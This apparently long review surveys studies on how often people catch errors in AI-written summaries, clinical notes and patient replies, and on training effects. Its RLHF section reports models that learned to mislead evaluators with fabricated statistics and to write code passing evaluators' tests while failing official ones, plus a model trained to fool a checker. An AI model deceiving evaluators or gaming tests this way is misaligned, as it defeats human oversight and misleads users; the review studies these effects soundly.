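| Task | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|
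| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Several news articles together | 5 | 62 |
| English news summarised in Chinese | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

GPT-4 did better or about as well on every task. These are error counts, not adjusted for length, so the longer summaries had more chances to contain errors. Pu and colleagues produced the "human" Chinese summaries by running English summaries through Google Translate and asking a graduate student to correct the result.

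Most of the errors in the human-written summaries were additions. Based on the percentages Pu and colleagues report, about 107 of the 151 flawed human sentences contained information missing from the source, compared with about 17 of GPT-4's 43. About 44 human sentences and 26 of GPT-4's misstated something in the source. The annotators did not have to establish whether the additions were true. For instance, a programmer describing a piece of code may know its purpose even if the code doesn't show it. Allowing outside knowledge could therefore remove most of the gap, though GPT-4 would still have fewer misstatements.

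In June 2026, Liu and colleagues disputed the claim using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other recent models. The source texts included Chinese novels, European Union laws and transcripts of scientific talks. Human raters rated the human-written summaries as more faithful, but often found GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent. Four automatic checkers also split each summary into separate statements and looked for support in the source and on the web. The human-written summaries again scored higher, by 4 to 13 percentage points on average.

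When Liu and colleagues turned off the web search, the human score on news reports about research papers fell to 69%, below the models' average of 74%. This reversal, described earlier, arose because the human writers had used outside knowledge to explain scientific ideas. The same effect may have put human writers at a disadvantage in 2023. But on the other four sets of texts, human summaries stayed about 6 points ahead even when checked only against the source. The checking rule therefore explains the reversal on science news, but not the whole disagreement between the two papers.

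(The scores themselves are not reliable estimates of prevalence. Even on the four sets where they did best, human summaries had 15% to 20% of their claims marked as unsupported by the source, and some of these are probably mistakes by the checkers, all of which ran on GPT-5.4.)

Text length may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and had language models score the summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Human-written summaries scored higher than the models' summaries by 0.26 points in the shortest group and 0.57 in the longest. Many of the texts in the 2023 study were news articles, which are easier for a model to summarize.

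The human summaries also differed. Liu and colleagues paid people to write 120 new ones, with the same detailed instructions as the models and up to two hours for each text. With these, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five sets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning the models may have seen the original human summaries during training, but better human writing could explain it equally well. "Human performance" in these studies can mean a carefully prepared summary or a programmer's one-line code comment, and GPT-4 may well have beaten the code comments without being able to match the carefully prepared summaries.

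Recent models can still make plain mistakes in a short summary. Liu and colleagues asked each of the five models to write an abstract of their paper and found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Claude's abstract named the wrong measure of agreement and gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven.

One of the eight reported errors is doubtful, however. The paper compares scores with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries. Gemini wrote that including these ratings mainly helps models on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as wrong, saying that the benefit is in coherence and conciseness. But in their results, including the ratings shrinks the average human lead by 0.14 points on faithfulness and by only 0.06 to 0.08 on each of the other three qualities. Gemini was right about faithfulness but wrong about informativeness,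 and the correction doesn't match the results either.

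## Doctors checking AI-written drafts and clinical summaries

Hospitals and clinics let software draft replies to patients, discharge summaries and visit notes, and rely on a clinician to correct any errors before approving each one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Great Britain, software that summarises consultations is not a medical device as long as a clinician reviews the summaries. Clinicians have medical training and often know the patient, so one might expect them to catch more errors than the paid annotators in other studies.

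### Flawed replies to patients

In a simulation for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

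For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, and seven to nine sent the draft unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). At least four physicians per flawed draft therefore made edits but still didn't adequately correct the error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the average miss rate as 66.6%. Only one physician corrected all four flawed drafts.

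Eighteen of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 15 called them safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had just approved one or more flawed replies.

The physicians were checking replies to patients, which is a different task from checking a summary. To catch most of these errors, they had to know what good advice would be, because a patient's message doesn't contain the current vaccination guidance or the name of the illness. Someone checking a summary has a source that settles most questions, but may have to search a long record to find the answer. The detection rate for summaries could therefore be higher or lower than a third. All 20 physicians saw the AI's drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

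Every physician saw the same 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less watchful, because people check a system less closely when it is usually right. If so, detection rates would fall further as models improve, much as radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Testing this would require a trial that varied the share of drafts with errors.

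In real clinics, clinicians can also ignore a draft, so its errors never reach a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received for patient messages in 2023 and 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use in live pilots and clinicians who nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. The simulation may therefore overstate how many flawed replies reach patients. It may still give a fair idea of how often clinicians miss errors in the drafts they use, unless they tend to discard the flawed ones.

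### What edited summaries can show

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. For each of 100 admissions in New York, the patient's own doctors wrote one version and a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the other. Ten residents (doctors still in specialist training) edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes with a patient's record, then three minutes to improve each text.

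Eight senior physicians, who also had ten minutes with the record, then compared the edited versions. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in unsupported content. They preferred the version that began as a physician's draft in 52 comparisons and the one that began as an AI draft in 19. Most of the 52 preferences were slight.

The AI drafts probably contained a little more unsupported content after editing. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. But the study compared only the errors that remained after editing, so it can't show whether the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with or the residents caught a smaller share of them.

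The first explanation seems at least as likely. The senior physicians attributed many of the faults to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool often confused the order because it worked from summaries of summaries, while the doctors who wrote the other version had treated the patient.

Residents changed 32% of the AI text and 45% of the physicians' text, but these percentages don't measure how well they detected errors, because they were also editing for completeness, length and flow. A resident could edit heavily by cutting needless detail and still miss an invented test result.

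Researchers have to follow a known error from the draft into the edited note to measure detection. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) did this for one error in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases in a simulated records system. After an hour's break, they wrote the notes again by editing drafts from a model based on Llama 3 8B. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced one left it in.

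Five out of six is a detection rate of 83%, but with so few physicians, the true rate for this error could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The rate for other errors could be quite different. The physicians had written up the same patient shortly before, which would have helped them notice a procedure that never happened. The apparent effect of experience is based on one person's note.

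Editing can also introduce errors. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, scored the notes for correctness out of 5. The unedited drafts averaged 4.45, the edited ones 4.38 and the handwritten ones 4.20. The raters did not agree closely about correctness, and the gap between edited and unedited drafts was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case. But the scores provide no evidence that the physicians' editing made the drafts more correct overall.

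In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged finished summaries instead of editing them. Seven primary care doctors, all of them co-authors, wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record, and three of the others rated both summaries with the full record available. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated it, before the relevant blood test had been done.

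The similar totals show similar accuracy only if the raters were equally good at finding mistakes in the human-written and GPT-4 summaries. As in the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on emergency visits, only the raters' own reviews identified errors, so the count omits any that all of them missed. The raters also guessed correctly 90% of the time whether a person or GPT-4 had written a summary, so they could have read the two kinds differently.

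The doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a record before summarising it. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes. A doctor who spends those seven minutes checking a summary against the record loses the time the summary was meant to save.

### Why doctors' own reports understate errors

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to use one for two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts it produced. They reported missing information in 18% of the rated notes, invented information in 11.5%, and information from the visit that was wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. In 32% of the rated notes, the physician considered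 at least one problem more than negligible. One note wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another said that a patient with ankle pain should start taking aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan.

Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so their figures are lower bounds if we ignore false alarms. These physicians reported that the scribe had invented information in 11.5% of notes. If they noticed 80% of the notes with invented information, the true rate was about 14%. If they noticed only a third, like the physicians who checked replies to patients, it was about 35%.

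The doctors probably missed some errors. They judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, with no recording to check against. A doctor who remembers the conversation has an advantage over an outsider, but may also read the intended meaning into a sentence that means something else. Most of the volunteers rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and the notes they skipped may have differed from the ones they rated.

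False alarms could inflate the figures, for example if a physician forgot saying something that the scribe recorded correctly. The question about omissions asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, so some of the 18% may reflect personal habits. The figure for invented information is therefore a more convincing lower bound than the one for omissions.

In a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, a scribe company compared two ways of finding errors in its own product's notes. Unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right and flagged every note that the clinicians did, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the flawed notes. If some of its flags were wrong, they caught a larger share.

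Records of editing can't replace such a comparison. In the California pilot, the scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 15% of them unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals watch the share of unedited notes for signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. That share would rise if doctors stopped reading carefully, but also if the scribe improved and left them less to correct. To tell the two apart, hospitals would need to know which unedited notes contained errors.

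### One set of notes under different standards

In an August 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues used AI models to look for errors instead of relying on a signing doctor to notice them. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American outpatient visits and scenarios that the team wrote. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes, and 5,898 suspected errors seemed important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each one with the transcript. They were told to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

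The panel confirmed 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many findings repeat each other, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. One replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, and named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes had no patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

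| | Taylor and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 356, from 2024 | 565, from 2026 |
| Who looked for errors | The physician who saw the patient | Language models |
| What they compared the note with | Memory of the visit | Transcript |
| Notes with at least one problem | 32% | 31.3% |
| Notes with an omission | 18% | 15.4% |

The two sets of figures are very close, but they don't confirm each other because the products, consultations and definitions of an error all differed. For the same reason, they can't show whether scribes improved between 2024 and 2026. The second column could easily have been different with another instruction or reviewing model. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the same suspected errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.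 The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 working alone found errors in 55% of the notes, about twice Claude's share.

Suppose a doctor flags 25 of 100 such notes, and the strict panel would confirm an error in each of the 25. The doctor has then detected 89% of the notes with errors under the strict standard (25 of 28) and 26% under the lenient one (25 of 97).

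Neither standard is clearly right. The strict panel favoured errors that a reviewer can settle by looking at the text. It confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but fewer than 5% of those where the note presented a plan as a completed action or a possibility as a fact. One that it did confirm was a note that recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet booked it. Such errors resemble the overstatement found in summaries of science, and an audit that rarely counts them will understate how often scribes make them. The lenient standard, however, includes faults that would matter little to the next doctor, such as correct information under the wrong heading.

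Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12. But they also judged all 13 of the suspected errors they saw that had been rejected to be real. Either doctors apply a standard closer to the lenient one or, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, they tend to agree when shown a possible error. In the simulation, by contrast, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed replies when nobody pointed out the problem.

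Fox's contact address is at the company Composo. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), mentions an automated faithfulness judge that the team runs in its own production evaluation. The team may therefore have an interest in showing that notes need automated checks, though it makes none of the scribes it audited. It has published its prompts and verdicts, so others can repeat the audit under a different standard.

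The audit didn't test whether doctors would have caught the errors. Fox and colleagues infer that fluent errors would be the easiest to miss, for instance when a patient says "yesterday" and the scribe writes a precise date. They suggest that the next study should test what reviewing doctors catch in these notes.

### Finding what is missing

An omission in a medical note can be as dangerous as a false statement, and omissions are hard to find. A reader can check whether an examination in the note happened by looking for it in the transcript. But to notice a missing allergy, the reader has to go through the source, decide what the note should contain and check whether each item is there.

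Automated judges are poor at detecting omissions. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues deleted a known fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and asked language models to score the flawed and intact versions. The eight judge designs gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The best results came from having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One such method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

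There is much less evidence about people. In Biro's simulation, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, and Fox and colleagues suggest that people may not share the models' particular weakness at spotting omissions. They call the comparison only indicative, and even that may overstate its value, because it rests on 20 physicians and four flawed drafts. The missing material was also urgent medical advice, and the patient's message described the symptoms that called for it. A doctor checking a summary of a week in hospital has no such prompt and may never learn that the missing fact exists.

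In their discharge study, Song and colleagues came close to measuring whether AI drafts lead physicians to leave out things they would otherwise have written. Their audit found six drafts with an omission. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item, so Song and colleagues concluded that the missing items were probably not very important. But the other 15 notes included the item, so the physician had thought it worth recording. The researchers could have checked whether those physicians put the item back when they edited the AI draft. If they did not, the draft had probably caused the omission. Song and colleagues made that check for the invented splint but not for the omissions.

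AI drafts may still leave out less than doctors do. In the hospital-course study, the senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as clearly more complete than the edited physician versions. The raters in Shemtob and colleagues' study thought GPT-4 was less likely than their fellow doctors to omit important information. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the models reported at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Some of these omissions were reasonable, since a good note leaves out much of what people say. But clinicians disagree about what a note may leave out, so an omission that one doctor thinks a reviewer should have caught may seem reasonable to another.

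Checking for a missing fact is much easier once someone names it. Fox and colleagues selected ten notes on which two automated methods gave opposite results, and asked the physician on their team whether a particular fact was in each note. The physician gave a definite answer every time and agreed with the method that checked facts one by one. The other method had passed some notes that left out a clindamycin allergy or a check of the patient's pulse. A list of expected facts might help doctors in the same way, but unlike this physician, a doctor signing a note doesn't already know which fact to look for.

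## Human checking before and after a model is trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval, which may be one reason readers would catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more outputs and choose the best. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any output. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

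People can penalise only the errors they notice. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 outputs are flawed and raters notice the flaw in 20 of them. Training might remove exactly those 20 flaws. The detection rate for the remaining errors would be zero, down from 50%, but readers would accept no more flawed outputs than before. Alternatively, the model might learn to make its errors look right, since that also raises approval. If 40 outputs were still flawed and raters noticed only 10, readers would accept 30 flawed outputs instead of 20. Approval training can't be the only reason errors become harder to find, because in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, stronger models' summaries were harder to criticise even without such training.

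### Two tasks with known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at checking a model after it is trained on human approval. The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

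For the reading task, the team trained the model with two rewards. One came from a "task-specific" reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from a "general" reward model trained on users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the team rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

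For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators could see the full passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues dropped careless candidates during practice rounds, including those who simply agreed with the model. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

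### What the evaluators accepted

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. The detection rate (last row) fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general reward, and from 70% to 52% on programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

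The undetected error rate rose too, and one can estimate by how much. Adding the share of outputs approved to the share of wrong verdicts counts every correct output once and every wrongly accepted output twice. Therefore

undetected error rate = (outputs approved + wrong verdicts − correct outputs) / 2

Assuming correctness did not change, the undetected error rate rose by about 11 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 on programming. This rise is consistent with the model having learned to make its errors look right. If it had instead removed the errors people notice, correctness would have improved.

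Some of the fall in detection may have occurred because evaluators were unsure less often, rather than because they spotted fewer errors. Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, even if the evaluator had not found an error. After the model was trained, evaluators of the reading task accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. Those who judged programs mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing "not sure", so these ratings are only a rough guide to what they believed.

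Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Those doing the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% on programming), so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The programming result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten people.

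One reading question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. Both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase. The earlier version gave a vague argument that publishers could spend the money they would otherwise have earned from subscriptions. The later one gave quotations with figures for the gains to national economies, including $16 billion a year for the United States, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Wen and colleagues say the model made up this evidence. Even genuine gains to national economies would not show that publishers had more money.

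The programs written after training often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed four such tests and fully convinced the evaluator that it was correct, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the official tests. These programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

### What a before-and-after comparison adds

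In the study of short-story summaries, the earlier and later models came from different stages of several products and summarised different stories. Wen and colleagues instead compared the same model on the same tasks before and after one stage of training. To calculate the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, they used only questions that both versions got wrong. The reading questions had two possible answers, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments for it.

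Their reference labels are also better than those in most studies of summaries. Tests and unhurried readers had already determined what was correct, so an error that every evaluator missed still counted.

Comparisons of commercial models can't isolate the effect of approval training in this way. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) compared several model families and found that at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the larger, more heavily trained models made some errors that people missed. But those models differed in size as well as training. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes that user supervision is not the solution. That goes further than the finding, because checking can catch many errors even if it misses some.

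It is less clear how far the results of Wen and colleagues apply to summaries. Their model had to defend one of two answers, whereas a summary usually doesn't argue for anything. Evaluators also had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught the invented quotations by searching for them. An older commercial model and a newer one have also usually both had some approval training, so the difference between them may be much smaller than the difference between a model with no such training and one with a lot.

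### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious problem in a published critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passages when scoring the arguments. The reward models therefore couldn't check whether an argument was right, and could reward it for sounding right.

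The language model was given only the opening of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified about 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. In most cases, then, the model could only guess and then justify its guess. When they repeated the original training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

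They then gave the whole passage to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 7B couldn't process texts of that length, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before answering and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

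When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had happened in the original setup. The full passages therefore account for most of the improvement in accuracy, but the other change must have come from the new model or the new instructions, which the researchers did not test separately.

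In reply, Wen's team said that the limited information was part of the design, because people who judge outputs in practice also have limited information. The first author added that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information to go on, and that the paper never mentions these choices. (An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the text does not discuss the omission.)

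A reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for raters who never open the source, but a poor one for the paper's own evaluators, who had the passage. The critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training lowers detection by as much as 24 points, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from this particular model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' ratings.

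They also did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the errors that remained after the corrected training. Their result still matters for how many errors get through. Suppose evaluators accepted wrong answers from the corrected model as often as in the original experiment, 47% of the time before training and 70% after:

| | Before training | After corrected training |
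|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 51% | 28% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 47% | 70% |
| Undetected error rate | 24% | 20% |

Even with the full drop in detection, slightly fewer wrong answers would get past the evaluators, because the model would make far fewer errors. This is only an illustration, since it combines figures from two different models, but it shows why the original paper's finding that correctness did not improve is as important as its finding that detection fell.

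The critique covers programming in less detail. Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. They did not retrain that model with longer limits.

### Rewarding accuracy or ease of checking

If the problem arises because raters miss certain errors, a reward that catches those errors should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. They then had people evaluate outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On programming, evaluators' confidence was also better calibrated.

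The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task, because the accurate reward did not depend on the argument. It therefore did not encourage the model to write persuasive arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure". Evaluators might have accepted more wrong answers if the reward had required both a correct answer and a good argument. The result for programs is better evidence that a more accurate reward helps, because there the reward applied directly to the text that evaluators read.

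However, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained one model to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the first model's solutions and less accurate at judging the second's. Training can therefore make a model's work easier or harder for people to check, even when the training uses no human verdicts.

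Wu and colleagues instead asked raters to compare answers with the supporting passages and mark each sentence that was wrong or unsupported. Checking a summary is much more like this than like choosing the better of two answers. A model trained on these marks made fewer errors of every kind they measured than one trained on overall preferences. Raters also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. But people also did part of the final evaluation, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to errors they missed.

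Researchers can also collect ratings after people learn how things turned out. In a human study for *RLHS* (2025), participants used an AI model to help them decide whether to buy a product. They rated the model immediately, rated it again after receiving more information, and could then return the product. The paper reports that models trained on simulated hindsight did better than those trained on immediate ratings, including on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. A similar test for summaries would have people rate a summary, read the source carefully and then rate the summary again.

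### Assertive writing and the errors people report

Raters may also overlook errors because a model writes confidently. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some outputs, the models were given hidden instructions to sound authoritative; for others, to sound cautious and uncertain; and for the rest, neither. Crowdworkers reported whether each output contained certain kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

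| Outputs with an error | Cautious | No instruction | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates the request, according to crowdworkers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Misstates the request, according to the researchers | 14.6% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| False fact, according to crowdworkers | 7.1% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| False fact, according to the researchers | 12.5% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

A summary request includes the article, so an output that misstates the request is unfaithful. As the writing became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer of these errors, but the researchers found at least as many. Crowdworkers caught at most about 58% of the unfaithful outputs in the cautious group and 13% in the assertive group, even if all their reports were correct.

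These detection rates are rough because they seem to come from only 48 to 59 outputs per style, of which 7 to 11 were unfaithful. Cautious outputs were often shorter and made fewer claims, so the errors may have differed as well as the tone. Judging by their pay, the crowdworkers seem to have typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs, and readers who take longer may depend less on tone. Hosking and colleagues don't report these rates separately for summaries.

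Hosking and colleagues offer some evidence that training on human approval makes models more assertive. People gave more assertive outputs higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), and Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs received similar ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

An assertive style can also make a summary overstate a cautious finding. Raters who prefer confident writing could then reward the error as well as miss it, which would fit Peters and Chin-Yee's suspicion about why chatbots exaggerate scientific results.

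## Readers who see the summary but not the source

The annotators, doctors and evaluators in the studies described so far were checking a text, and most had its source. People who read a summary in daily life usually have neither the source nor any instruction to look for errors. They want to find out which radio to buy or what a trial found without reading the original. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people use AI systems' answers, notes that people seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

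Without the source, a reader can notice an error only if it is implausible, contradicts another part of the summary or conflicts with something the reader already knows. Readers might notice that the AI scribes named a patient "Gemzar" or reported physical examinations conducted by telephone, but many errors contain no such clue.

Suppose a trial report says that a drug "may help some patients" with back pain, and the summary says that it "helps patients". The claim is plausible and fits the rest of the summary, so only someone who already knew the trial could object. If another trial had found that a drug helped nearly everyone, "helps patients" would be a faithful summary. A reader without the source can't tell these cases apart. The detection rate for such sentences therefore equals the false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. Being more suspicious would raise both rates equally.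 Peters and Chin-Yee found overstatements like this one more often in newer models' summaries of science than in older models'.

### Product reviews with a changed tone

A summary can also mislead a shopper by changing the tone of a review. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of tone whenever the two labels differed. The figures for the individual models come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and from the researchers' replies to its reviewers:

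| Summaries with a changed tone | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The average of these twelve figures is 26.4%, the rate in the final paper. UC San Diego's own announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, presents this figure as the share of reviews whose tone changed, but the average for reviews alone is 22%.

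Neither figure measures how often summaries contain errors, because a summary can change the label without saying anything false. In the researchers' example, a customer likes many things about a Samsung tablet but is returning it because of its storage, speakers and battery. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary gives less space to the praise, so the label changes from neutral to negative, but the review supports every statement in the summary.

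Some of the changes may also be labelling mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would receive different labels even if no summary changed the tone. It probably tends to mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, which would produce fewer false changes. The measured rate for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models was close to that 15%. The two newest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the tone more often than those three, but this is weak evidence of a trend because there are so few models and the measure is so rough.

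### What the purchase experiment measured

To test whether a changed tone affects decisions, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or AI-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They chose extreme cases, in which the original was neutral or negative and the model's summary was wrongly positive. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and in 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

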